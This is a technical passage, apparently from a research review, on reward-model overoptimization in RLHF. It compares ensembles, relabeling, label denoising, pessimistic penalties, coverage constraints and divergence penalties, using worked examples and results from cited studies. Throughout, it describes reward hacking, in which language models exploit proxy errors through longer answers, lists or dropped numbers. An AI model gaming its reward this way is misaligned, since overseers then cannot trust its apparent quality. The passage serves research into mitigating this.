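If reward models' errors have a shared variance of 0.3 and an independent variance of 0.7, averaging five models leaves an error variance of $0.3 + 0.7/5 = 0.44$. The table shows the effect on best-of-100, assuming that gold reward has variance 1 and that gold reward and the error components are normal and independent.

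| Reward models averaged | Error variance | Gold reward of the winner | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 1.95 | 1.27 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 2.09 | 0.92 |
| 20 | 0.34 | 2.17 | 0.73 |
| Unlimited | 0.30 | 2.20 | 0.66 |

Disagreement, the variance of the $K$ scores around their average, depends only on $u$. Here it would be about 0.7 whether the shared variance was 0.3 or 30.

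Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that no analysis of the scores can separate gold reward from the error that the reward models share, $c$. Adding any function of the outputs to gold reward and subtracting it from $c$ leaves every score unchanged. A gold variance of 1 with a shared error variance of 0.3 is therefore indistinguishable from a gold variance of 1.3 with no shared error.

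Measuring shared error requires an outside measure of quality, but noise in that measure can't be told apart from shared error. If the reward models' shared error has variance 0.3 and human ratings have random error with variance 0.2, subtracting the ratings from every model's scores makes the shared variance appear to be 0.5. Afrin and Shihab show that using two outside measures with unrelated errors solves this problem, because their noise cancels when we compare the two sets of error estimates.

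Some disagreement is also harmless. A reward model's zero point is arbitrary for each prompt, so one model may score every answer to a prompt 2 points higher than another does. Both models still give the same answer the highest score.

### Two halves of the same comparisons

Lambert's example of a split-data test comes from the AI company Anthropic. In the test, the scores of reward models trained on separate halves of the data diverged after about 150,000 training samples. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used about 140,000 human comparisons and reward models of 52 billion parameters in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

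To study the effect of reward-model size, Bai and colleagues trained language models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In one set of runs, they trained every language model against the largest reward model, and in another, they trained each against a reward model of its own size. The language models trained against small reward models eventually scored poorly on a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the other half of the preference data. Bai and colleagues concluded that larger reward models are more robust, as Gao and colleagues later found using a gold reward model.

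The gap between the two reward models' scores is only part of the shortfall in gold reward. With the variances above, outputs that score 2.0 on the first reward model average 1.3 on the second but only 1.0 in gold reward, so comparing the two scores would reveal 0.7 of a shortfall of 1.0. In the test by Bai and colleagues, the two reward models shared annotators, pretraining and the language models that wrote the answers. The test also limited answers to 32 tokens, which left little room for errors about length.

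The gap also does not show that label noise caused the divergence. The halves contained different outputs as well as different labels, and both halves constrain the scores least on rare outputs. Two reward models with error-free labels could therefore also diverge once training reached such outputs.

Bai and colleagues have more direct evidence about coverage. They trained one reward model on about 44,000 comparisons of early outputs, and another on the same number drawn equally from early outputs, best-of-$n$ winners and outputs of models trained by reinforcement learning. People preferred the language model trained against the second reward model. The amount of data can't explain this result, since it was equal, but cleaner labels might, because the researchers suspect that their annotators improved during the project.

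### Identical labels, different seeds

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models at a time on the same comparisons for 46,000 prompts. They changed only the random seed, which sets the initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the examples. A 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold reward. In half of the experiments, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels, using the same flips for all five models.

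They combined the five scores in three ways:

- The mean.
- The worst case, which is the lowest of the five scores.
- An uncertainty-weighted score, which is the mean minus a multiple of the variance among the five.

The mean score only partly protects against a single bad reward model. If one of the five models overrates an output by 10 points, the mean rises by 2, whereas the lowest score doesn't change.

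With 44-million-parameter reward models and best-of-12,500, all three methods improved final gold reward over a single reward model, by about 30% with error-free labels and 75% with flipped ones. These percentages depend on where zero is set on the gold-reward scale. With flipped labels, gold reward still eventually fell under the mean, but not under the other two methods. Also with flipped labels, the ensembles' answers beat those chosen by single reward models in about 58% of direct comparisons.

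In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted scores reduced the downturn but didn't remove it. Adding a small penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, removed it with no visible loss of performance. With flipped labels, a single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered gold reward.

These results show that the seed matters a great deal. All five reward models learned from the same comparisons, but only some produced a downturn. Their loss on held-out comparisons didn't predict which ones would, and the model with the highest loss didn't produce one.

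Label noise caused some of the errors that averaging removed. Coste and colleagues found that the variance among reward models started much higher with flipped labels, which would not happen if identical wrong labels always caused identical errors. A likely reason is that a network can fit contradictory labels in many ways, and the seed affects which one it finds. Label noise therefore contributes to both $c$ and $u$, but this experiment can't show in what proportion.

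Disagreement also grew during reinforcement learning. When the reward was the mean of the reward models' scores, the variance among them almost tripled with error-free labels and grew by a factor of about 2.5 with flipped ones. The increase with error-free labels can't come from label noise. The language model may have moved to outputs that the data constrained poorly, or learned to produce outputs that one reward model happened to overrate. When the reward was the uncertainty-weighted score instead, the variance with flipped labels rose by only about 20%.

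Coste and colleagues also found overoptimization hard to observe in best-of-$n$ without label noise, even though they drew about twelve times as many candidates as AlpacaFarm did by default. This is some evidence against the idea that AlpacaFarm found no downturn with reliable labels only because it drew too few candidates. However, their reward models were also trained on several times as many comparisons.

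### Different pretraining

A reward model also inherits errors from the language model it is fine-tuned from. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured these errors by pretraining five copies of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes. The copies differed only in the random seed, which affected their initial weights and the text they saw. The researchers then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same human comparisons, producing 25 reward models per task and size.

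The 25 reward models' accuracies on ordinary test comparisons varied by less than a percentage point. To see whether the models still agreed after selection, Eisenstein and colleagues chose outputs with one model and scored them with the others. The table shows how much the average score rose, compared with a single random output, for best-of-64 on summaries of Reddit posts and best-of-32 on an assistant's replies.

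| Task and reward-model size | Gain according to the reward model that chose | According to others with the same pretraining | According to others with different pretraining | Share confirmed across pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 1.39 | 1.32 | 1.11 | 80% |
| Summaries, 770 million | 2.12 | 1.96 | 1.56 | 74% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 2.21 | 1.96 | 1.68 | 76% |
| Replies, 220 million | 1.61 | 1.48 | 1.25 | 78% |
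| Replies, 770 million | 1.56 | 1.41 | 1.24 | 79% |
| Replies, 3 billion | 1.71 | 1.51 | 1.38 | 81% |

About a fifth to a quarter of the apparent gain was specific to one reward model's seeds. In most rows, more of this came from pretraining than from fine-tuning. An ensemble whose members share their pretraining can't average away the part that came from pretraining. The remaining 74% to 81% combines real improvement with errors that all 25 reward models share, and these scores can't separate the two.

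Ensembles whose members differed in pretraining did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, as we would expect from the table. On summaries, best-of-64 with a single 3-billion-parameter reward model beat the starting model's output 85.3% of the time. Averaging five reward models that differed only in fine-tuning raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five that differed in pretraining raised it to 90.0%. A larger T5 reward model, trained on the same comparisons, judged the outputs.

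Reinforcement learning produced actual downturns in gold reward with the smallest reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues trained language models with several strengths of KL penalty. The table compares the highest gold reward at any strength with the gold reward at the weakest penalty. The larger T5 model again provides the gold reward.

| Source of the reward | Summaries, highest | Summaries, weakest penalty | Replies, highest | Replies, weakest penalty |
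|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | −0.40 | −1.78 | 1.43 | −0.35 |
| Mean of five, different fine-tuning | −0.39 | −1.31 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Mean of five, different pretraining | −0.34 | −0.82 | 1.75 | 1.22 |

Varying the pretraining removed about two thirds of the decline on both tasks. The remaining third can't all be attributed to errors the models share, because averaging five reward models still leaves a fifth of the variance from their independent errors. Averaging can also narrow the spread of the scores, which makes the same KL penalty relatively stronger.

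### Errors that survive every ensemble

Eisenstein and colleagues found that language models learned several habits even when the reward came from an ensemble whose members differed in pretraining. On the assistant task, lists rose to about 50% of replies, though they made up only about 8% of both preferred and rejected replies in the human comparisons. On the summarization task, summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. On a third task, which rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Ensembles helped little there, probably because every reward model favored the same simple strategy.

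The researchers think that training moved the outputs into regions where all the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong direction. This explanation fits the summaries well, because people slightly preferred longer ones and the reward models apparently extrapolated that preference far beyond the lengths in the data. It fits the lists less well, because the comparisons show no preference for lists that the models could have extrapolated. The effect also wasn't common to all five reward models, since only three of them pushed the share of lists to about 50% when used alone.

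The judge can share such errors too. When Eisenstein and colleagues repeated the evaluation with PaLM 2, a general-purpose language model not trained on these comparisons, they found more cases in which stronger reinforcement learning made outputs worse. The T5 judge had apparently missed some of the damage because it learned from the same comparisons as the reward models. An outside measure that makes the same mistakes as the reward models leads to an underestimate of shared error, although unrelated noise in the measure has the opposite effect.

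The members of later ensembles often have even more in common. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists designs that use fewer resources, including one in which several scoring layers share a single network and another in which each member adds a small set of trained weights (LoRA) to the same network. In both designs, every member inherits any errors from that network's pretraining.

### What agreement and disagreement can prove

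The answer-length example shows how misleading both can be. True quality is $2L - L^2$, and suppose each reward model learns from 1,000 noisy labels on answers with lengths between 0 and 0.8. The reward models are either straight lines, which can't fit the true curve, or parabolas, which can. The table shows their typical disagreement (standard deviation) and typical error at $L = 2$.

| Reward models | Labels | Disagreement at $L = 2$ | Error at $L = 2$ |
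|---|---|---|---|
| Straight lines | Fresh for each model | 0.22 | 2.5 |
| Straight lines | Same for all | 0 | 2.5 |
| Parabolas | Fresh for each model | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Parabolas | Same for all | 0 | 1.7 |

Parabolas fitted to the same labels agree perfectly, yet their error comes entirely from label noise. Agreement on a bad output therefore doesn't prove extrapolation failure if the reward models learned from the same labels. (Fitting a parabola has only one solution, so the seed has no effect here. Neural networks trained on the same labels would disagree somewhat, as those of Coste and colleagues did.)

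With fresh labels, disagreement reveals the full error of the parabolas but less than a tenth of the error of the straight lines. In both cases, disagreement grows with distance from the data. For the straight lines, it rises from 0.03 in the middle of the training range to 0.22 at $L = 2$. An experimenter who saw only this growth could not tell whether the error at $L = 2$ was mostly random or systematic. High disagreement on unusual outputs shows that the data constrain the scores poorly there, but it doesn't show that noisy labels are the cause.

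Some methods assume a closer link between disagreement and error. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, combines the disagreement among an ensemble's value estimates with the variance among annotators, and assumes that together they set an upper limit on the expected reward error. The method reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6% in grid worlds and simulated robotics. But the assumption fails for straight lines fitted to unlimited error-free labels, where both kinds of uncertainty are zero and the error at $L = 2$ is still 2.5. In a 2022 study of language reward models by Gleave and Irving, cited by Afrin and Shihab, an ensemble's estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to its actual error.

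Agreement is much stronger evidence when each reward model is trained on its own outputs and labels. If an output is selected for its high score under one such model, several others also score it highly, and people judge it to be bad, independent label noise is an unlikely cause. This inference depends on selecting with only one model, because selecting by the average score would favor outputs on which the models' independent errors happened to coincide. Even then, the shared error could come from annotators' consistent mistakes or common pretraining rather than from unfamiliar outputs.

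### Which variation isolates which error

To attribute disagreement to a cause, an experimenter has to vary one thing at a time.

| What differs between the reward models | What stays the same | Error that the disagreement measures |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning seed | Outputs, labels, pretraining | Chance effects of initial weights and example order |
| Labels, drawn again for the same outputs | Outputs, seed, pretraining | Label noise |
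| Outputs, drawn again from the same source, with error-free labels | Seed, pretraining | Having only a finite sample of outputs |
| Pretraining seed | Outputs, labels, fine-tuning seed | Errors inherited from pretraining |

Coste and colleagues varied the fine-tuning seed, and Eisenstein and colleagues varied both the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds. Bai and colleagues changed the outputs and labels together. None of them relabeled the same outputs, so their experiments didn't isolate the contribution of label noise.

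Resampling the comparisons with replacement, a common way to make ensembles more diverse, doesn't isolate it either. A large resample has a 63% chance of containing any given comparison, so a mislabeled comparison has a 40% chance of appearing in both of two resamples, with the same wrong label.

Relabeling is easy when a gold reward model supplies the labels, because the experimenter only has to redraw each choice using the Bradley-Terry formula. But neural network training is sensitive to small changes. A few different labels alter every later update, so new labels also cause some of the variation that a new seed would. The experimenter can separate the two effects with a grid like that of Eisenstein and colleagues, with five sets of labels and five seeds for each. Suppose that scores have a variance of 0.40 across seeds, and that the five-seed averages have a variance of 0.28 across label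 sets. Leftover seed variation accounts for $0.40/5 = 0.08$ of the 0.28, so label noise accounts for the other 0.20.

Repeating the measurement on best-of-$n$ winners at increasing $n$, with a separate reward model choosing them, would show how each component changes as outputs become rarer. If the label-noise component grew along with the error measured against the gold reward, cleaner or more plentiful labels should help. If the components in the table stayed small while the average score moved further above the gold reward, the growing error would be systematic, and extrapolation failure would be the more likely cause.

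## Which remedies work against which cause

Developers can reduce random error by cleaning their labels or collecting more of them, but cleaner labels don't teach a reward model to judge kinds of output that nobody has labeled. To limit bad extrapolation, they can keep the language model close to labeled outputs or lower the scores of unfamiliar ones. More general measures, such as stopping optimization early, limit the damage from both causes, so developers can use them without knowing which cause is responsible, but these measures can also prevent real improvements.

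### Labeling the same pair more than once

Suppose that every label has an independent 25% chance of marking the worse output as better. That rate is realistic. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, cite 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers, which is about what we would expect if each were wrong a quarter of the time. If three annotators label a pair and the majority decides, the result is wrong only when at least two of them are wrong:

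$$3 \times 0.25^2 \times 0.75 + 0.25^3 \approx 0.16$$

With five annotators, the error rate falls to about 10%. The developer pays three or five times as much for each pair.

Voting helps only if annotators make different mistakes. If 60% of annotators would choose the worse answer in some pair, perhaps because it is longer, a majority vote of three will be wrong on that pair 65% of the time, and a vote of five 68% of the time.

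### Correcting and smoothing labels

Developers can also look for wrong labels without paying for new ones. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same comparisons in different random orders, then averaged their score gaps between the preferred and rejected outputs in each pair. For about a quarter of the comparisons in Anthropic's dataset, the ten models on average scored the rejected output higher, even though they had been trained on the opposite label.

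Many of those labels were probably wrong. On separate test comparisons, GPT-4 agreed with the original label for 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest gaps and 95.6% of the 500 with the highest. Reward models trained only on the lowest-gap comparisons did worse than guessing, and they improved once the researchers flipped the labels.

This correction can also make a systematic error worse. If all ten models have learned to favor long answers, the correction is most likely to flip the comparisons in which a short answer won, and these are the best evidence against that bias.

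Label smoothing is a milder treatment. If $\Delta$ is the preferred output's score minus the rejected output's, and $\sigma$ is the Bradley-Terry curve that turns a score gap into a probability, smoothing replaces the usual training loss with

$$-(1-\alpha)\log\sigma(\Delta) - \alpha\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

Label smoothing limits how far a single comparison can push two scores apart. It doesn't make the labels cleaner, because the smoothed loss equals the average loss we would get by flipping each label with probability $\alpha$. In the three-option example of Zhu and colleagues, one mistaken comparison put a worthless option infinitely far above the best one. Smoothing with $\alpha = 0.1$ reduces that lead to $\log 9$, or about 2.2, but the worthless option still comes first.

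If a developer knows that a fraction $f$ of labels were flipped at random, they can model the probability that a label favors an output as $f + (1-2f)\,\sigma(\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is that output's score minus the other's. Ordinary fitting compresses the score gaps, but this correction recovers the true gaps given unlimited comparisons. It does not remove the error from finite data.

Wang and colleagues then ran reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. With an ordinary reward model, the KL divergence rose sharply and fluctuated late in training, but with the denoised ones it rose steadily. In GPT-4's evaluations, the language models trained with denoised reward models did clearly better on harmful prompts, but the improvement on ordinary requests was smaller. The evaluations compared only finished language models, so they don't show whether denoising delayed or removed a downturn.

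### Shrinking the scores

Multiplying every score by the same shrinkage factor corrects the expected gain, which can remove a shortfall and help a developer decide whether drawing more outputs is worthwhile. But it can't prevent a downturn, because it leaves the ranking unchanged and best-of-$n$ selects the same output as before.

Shrinkage changes which output is selected only if it treats outputs differently. In the earlier example, 1% of outputs were rare, and their random error was ten times as large as that of common outputs. Selecting the output with the highest expected gold reward, given its proxy reward and whether it is rare or common, gives an average gold reward of 3.1 at $n = 1{,}000$ and 3.7 at $n = 10{,}000$, compared with 1.16 and −0.18 when selecting by raw score. This removes the downturn without changing the labels or the reward model, but the developer has to know how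 reliable each score is.

### Pessimistic scoring

Pessimistic methods use a rougher version of the same idea. They subtract a multiple $\lambda$ of each score's estimated uncertainty, so that an output wins only if it scores well even on an unfavorable guess. If the developer knows the two standard deviations in the rare-output example, best-of-10,000 gives roughly these results:

| Penalty strength $\lambda$ | Winners of the rare kind | Gold reward |
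|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | −0.2 |
| 1 | 52% | 1.7 |
| 2 | 5% | 3.5 |
| 3 | under 1% | 3.7 |

The penalty works here because rare outputs are mostly bad. If they were worth 5 on average, a rare output would need a proxy reward of about 10.7 to win best-of-100 at $\lambda = 3$. Only about 4% of rare outputs would score that high, so the developer would lose most of the best outputs.

Nobody knows the uncertainty of a real reward model, and much of the theory concerns how to estimate it. Zhu and colleagues proposed a method in 2023 that Liu and colleagues describe in their 2024 paper on overoptimization. It scores a language model by the lowest average reward that the model gets from any reward function in a confidence region, which contains roughly the functions that fit the comparisons nearly as well as the best one. The guarantee covers only rewards that are linear in known features, and the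 search over reward functions is impractical for language models.

Liu and colleagues instead pick the reward function that minimizes the sum of its error on the comparisons and the average reward it gives the language model. They prove that under mild conditions this amounts to adding an imitation term to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The imitation term rewards the language model for reproducing answers that the data covers well, such as the preferred ones.

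One of their examples has three possible answers, with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The starting model gives them 45%, 45% and 10% of the time, and the only comparison in the training data correctly ranks the first answer above the second. DPO's loss depends only on the ratio of those two answers' probabilities, so any model that never gives the second answer minimizes it. Such a model can give the first and third answers half the time each, which lowers the average true reward from 0.675 to 0.5. With the imitation term, the model always gives the first answer. Label noise doesn't cause this failure, since the only label is correct, and DPO's built-in KL term doesn't prevent it.

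### A pessimistic version of best-of-n

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, estimate unfamiliarity without an ensemble. They train a small network on answers that the language model normally writes to predict the reward model's internal features. The network predicts well on typical answers but badly on unusual ones, so they use its squared prediction error as a penalty. Best-of-$n$ then selects the answer with the highest score after subtracting the penalty.

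Training the network requires prompts and sampled answers but no labels, so the penalty measures only how unusual an answer is and doesn't directly measure how noisy the labels were.

Yu and colleagues tested the method on answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, with an OpenAssistant reward model and up to 512 candidates. They trained the penalty network only on GSM8K. MATH-500 has harder math problems, and BIG-Bench Hard covers other kinds of reasoning. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, first at the best $n$ and then at $n = 512$.

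| Task | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 81.3 → 80.3 | 82.6 → 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 12.3 → 10.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3 → 1.7 | 22.9 → 22.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |

The penalty greatly reduced the downturn on GSM8K and didn't need precise tuning. At $n = 512$, accuracy was 80% to 81% with 60% or 80% of the weight on the penalty. Yu and colleagues also tried predicting the features of a randomly initialized network instead of the reward model's, but accuracy at $n = 512$ never exceeded 75%. A more powerful prediction network didn't help either, apparently because it also predicted the features of unusual answers well.

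The penalty alone, which ignores the reward model's score, did better than the combination on two of the three tasks. A typical answer to such problems may simply be more likely to be right. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model scored a long, wrong answer in the wrong format higher, while the penalty favored a short, correct answer in the required format. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the penalty acting as a second signal of quality, not from avoiding the reward model's extrapolation errors.

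### When pessimism goes too far

In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) argue that judging a language model by its worst plausible reward is often too cautious. They instead judge it by its worst plausible regret, which is how far its reward falls short of the best model's under the same reward function.

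Suppose a prompt has two possible answers with proxy rewards of 1 and 0, and the errors in the two scores could total as much as 1.5. Maximizing the worst-case reward means giving each answer half the time, which ignores the scores. Minimizing the worst-case regret means giving the higher-scoring answer 83% of the time. If the scores are right, minimizing regret earns an average reward of 0.83, compared with 0.5 for maximizing the worst-case reward.

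In the experiment, the highest gold reward was 1.43 with the regret method and 0.79 with the worst-case method. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached 1.20 or 1.27, depending on the algorithm, so worst-case pessimism lowered the peak. These figures don't show how far gold reward fell afterward.

### Keeping the language model on covered outputs

A developer can also stop the language model from producing unfamiliar outputs, instead of adjusting their scores. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this one token at a time. Its reward model keeps the layer that predicts the next token, adds the usual scoring layer, and is trained both to score answers and to predict the tokens in the comparison data. A token counts as unsupported if the reward model gives it a probability below 1 in 10,000.

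The method applies the constraint during reinforcement learning through the value network, which estimates how much reward a partial answer will lead to. After an unsupported token, the method sets the target for this estimate to −15, lower than any reward the answer could receive. Other tokens keep their usual targets. Dai and colleagues prove that, in an idealized version of the method, the language model keeps improving until it is the best possible one that uses only supported tokens.

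With an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model and three sizes of proxy, gold reward kept rising under this method, while most of the alternatives overoptimized. Dai and colleagues also trained a reward model on an existing preference dataset and had GPT-4o judge the results. Ordinary reinforcement learning beat the starting model 50.8% of the time after 79 steps and 46.8% after 158, while the constrained version beat it 57.5% and 61.5% of the time.

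To check whether unsupported tokens mark the region where the reward model fails, they compared answers produced during ordinary training with answers from the starting model. In three runs, the proxy agreed with the gold reward model on 72% to 76% of pairs when answers contained only supported tokens, and on 58% to 62% when they did not. This fits the extrapolation explanation but doesn't establish it. Unsupported answers became more common later in training, when the language model had been learning from the proxy's errors for longer, and random errors reinforced by optimization would also lower the agreement.

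A more direct test is to add noise to the labels. When Dai and colleagues corrupted 15% of the proxy's training labels, every method reached a lower gold reward than it had without the added noise, but the constrained version still avoided the downturn. The constraint evidently doesn't depend on clean labels, but it doesn't undo the harm from noisy ones either. However, 15% is a fairly low noise level. In AlpacaFarm, flipping 17.5% of labels produced no downturn, while flipping 25% did.

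Checking one token at a time can also miss answers that are very unlikely as a whole. Suppose that at every step past the normal length, the training answers would continue 5% of the time. Each extra token could then easily pass the threshold, although 100 such steps in a row would have a probability of about $10^{-130}$. In the experiments, though, answers stayed at a moderate length, whereas ordinary training pushed them toward the maximum.

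### Stopping early, smaller n and KL penalties

Stopping early, drawing fewer candidates and penalizing KL divergence all limit optimization without identifying which outputs the reward model misjudges. Whether they help depends on the kind of error. With independent normal error and a shrinkage factor of 0.5, using best-of-100 instead of best-of-1,000 lowers gold reward by about 0.5. In the answer-length example, the same change avoids a loss of 1.24.

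A developer can't tell from the proxy reward alone when to stop training. Dai and colleagues tested Constrained PPO, a 2023 method by Moskovitz and colleagues that uses trial runs to find the proxy reward at which gold reward begins to fall. Later runs hold the proxy reward near that value and keep the KL divergence small. In the test, the proxy reward stayed near the target, but gold reward kept changing, because outputs with the same proxy reward can differ in quality. Developers therefore need an outside measure to choose a stopping point, such as regular human judgments during training.

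KL penalties have a mixed record. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, combining a small penalty with an ensemble removed the remaining downturn without visibly hurting performance. In Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, the penalty seems to have stopped progress well before the reward model's errors did. Dai and colleagues varied the penalty strength and found that gold reward fell at KL divergences where their constrained version was still improving. The penalty doesn't distinguish between unfamiliar outputs and familiar ones that have become more common, since both can produce the same KL divergence. It can also fail completely when errors are heavy-tailed.

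The chi-squared divergence gives stronger protection. Let $w(y) = \pi(y)/\pi_0(y)$ be the factor by which optimization has changed an output's probability. Then

$$\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w^2] - 1$$

If the reward model's root-mean-square error on the starting model's outputs is $\varepsilon$, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits the average error after optimization:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\text{error}] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w \cdot \text{error}] \le \varepsilon\sqrt{1 + \chi^2}$$

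The limit holds for any error, random or systematic. For best-of-$n$, $1 + \chi^2$ equals $n^2/(2n-1)$, or roughly $n/2$, so choosing a smaller $n$ is a simple way to reduce the chi-squared divergence. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the average error can't exceed 0.71 at $n = 100$ or 2.24 at $n = 1{,}000$.

The two penalties also treat extreme scores differently. The best model under a KL penalty multiplies an output's probability by an amount that grows exponentially with its score. Under a chi-squared penalty, the multiplier is $\max(0,\, p - c)/\beta$, which grows only linearly. Here $p$ is the proxy reward, $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, and the constant $c$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If scores are standard normal and one bad output wrongly scores 10, a KL penalty with coefficient 1 makes that output about 13,000 times more likely, while a chi-squared penalty of $\tfrac{1}{2}\chi^2$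 makes it only 11 times more likely. The average proxy reward still rises by 0.8 under the chi-squared penalty, compared with 1.0 under the KL penalty.

Huang, Block and colleagues, who proved the 2025 lower bound for selection methods, also proposed a version of best-of-$n$ with chi-squared regularization. According to Yu and colleagues, its accuracy doesn't fall as $n$ grows, but with most models it struggles to beat ordinary best-of-$n$ run at its best $n$. If they are right, the main benefit is that the developer doesn't have to find the best $n$. Yu and colleagues were promoting a rival method, although Adam Block is an author of both papers.

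### Spending a fixed labeling budget

A developer with money for more labels can relabel old pairs, label new pairs of the same kind, or label new kinds of output. Suppose 10,000 pairs have one label each, 25% of the labels are wrong, and the shrinkage factor is 0.5. As with flipped labels, a comparison with error rate $e$ is worth at most $(1-2e)^2$ times as much as an error-free one. The table is based on the assumptions that comparisons are worth this maximum and that random error variance is inversely proportional to their total worth.

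| Labels bought | Use | Error rate after voting | Worth in error-free comparisons | Gold reward, best-of-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 pairs, once | 25% | 2,500 | 1.77 |
| 30,000 | 10,000 pairs, three times | 16% | 4,727 | 2.03 |
| 30,000 | 30,000 pairs, once | 25% | 7,500 | 2.17 |
| 50,000 | 10,000 pairs, five times | 10% | 6,288 | 2.12 |
| 50,000 | 50,000 pairs, once | 25% | 12,500 | 2.29 |

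Labeling new pairs works better than relabeling the same pairs at the same cost. The labels are much noisier, but each new pair also adds information about new outputs. Repeated labels make more sense when suitable outputs are scarce or when a few comparisons have to be right, as in a test set.

Suppose there is also a gap in coverage. The old pairs came from an earlier language model that never wrote a certain kind of answer, and 1% of the current model's answers are of that kind. Each is worth −1, but the reward model scores them so high that one is chosen whenever any appear, which happens for 63% of prompts at $n = 100$. The next table compares ways to allocate 20,000 extra labels, assuming that labels on the new kind don't help rank the old kinds and that 1,000 such labels are enough to correct its score.

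| Use of 20,000 extra labels | Gold reward, noise only | Gold reward, noise and missing coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None bought | 1.77 | 0.01 |
| Two more labels on each old pair | 2.03 | 0.11 |
| 20,000 new pairs of the old kinds | 2.17 | 0.16 |
| 20,000 pairs with the new kind | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 19,000 of the old kinds, 1,000 with the new kind | 2.16 | 2.16 |

No amount of work on familiar outputs helps much if coverage is missing, and labels on the new kind of output are wasted if noise is the only problem. A developer who doesn't know which problem they have can put 5% of the extra labels into new kinds of output and lose almost nothing if coverage turns out to be fine. The example makes the favorable assumption that the developer knows which new kind to label. In practice, the outputs that best-of-$n$ selects at large $n$ are a good place to look.

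### What a successful remedy says about the cause

A remedy identifies a cause only if it changes one thing. Relabeling the same pairs of outputs changes only the labels, so if it removes a downturn, label noise was necessary for that downturn. Extrapolation could still have contributed, because Tien and colleagues found that noise can make a reward model extrapolate worse. If relabeling doesn't remove the downturn, random error from having too few comparisons could still be a cause.

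Uniform shrinkage can't remove a downturn, but it can help identify its cause. Under independent normal error, a shrinkage factor estimated at small $n$ also works at large $n$. In the answer-length example, the gain in gold reward is 62% of the gain in proxy reward at $n = 10$ and 8% at $n = 100$, and the gold gain is negative at $n = 1{,}000$. A declining ratio rules out independent normal error, although heavy-tailed random error would also produce one.

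If pessimism or a coverage constraint works, the harmful scores were probably on unusual outputs. The errors in those scores could still have been random, because a pessimistic penalty also removes the downturn in the rare-output example, which comes entirely from random error with mean zero. Success with early stopping, a smaller $n$, or a KL or chi-squared penalty is even weaker evidence about the cause, because these remedies can limit the damage from almost any error that optimization exploits.

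Some remedies are designed to target both causes. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) blame reward hacking on noisy annotations and neural networks' tendency to learn shortcuts, such as rewarding length. Their reward model adds up a small number of non-negative factors and treats both the factors and their weights as uncertain. They report less overoptimization, but an improvement from the full method can't show which of the two problems the method solved.

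An experimenter could learn more by testing the remedies together, training with single or repeated labels, each with and without a coverage constraint, and measuring gold reward in all four conditions. In the answer-length example, only the constraint would remove the downturn. If label noise caused large random errors scattered over ordinary-looking outputs, only repeated labels would help. If the noise caused harm mainly on rare outputs, either remedy could work alone, and adding the other would help little.
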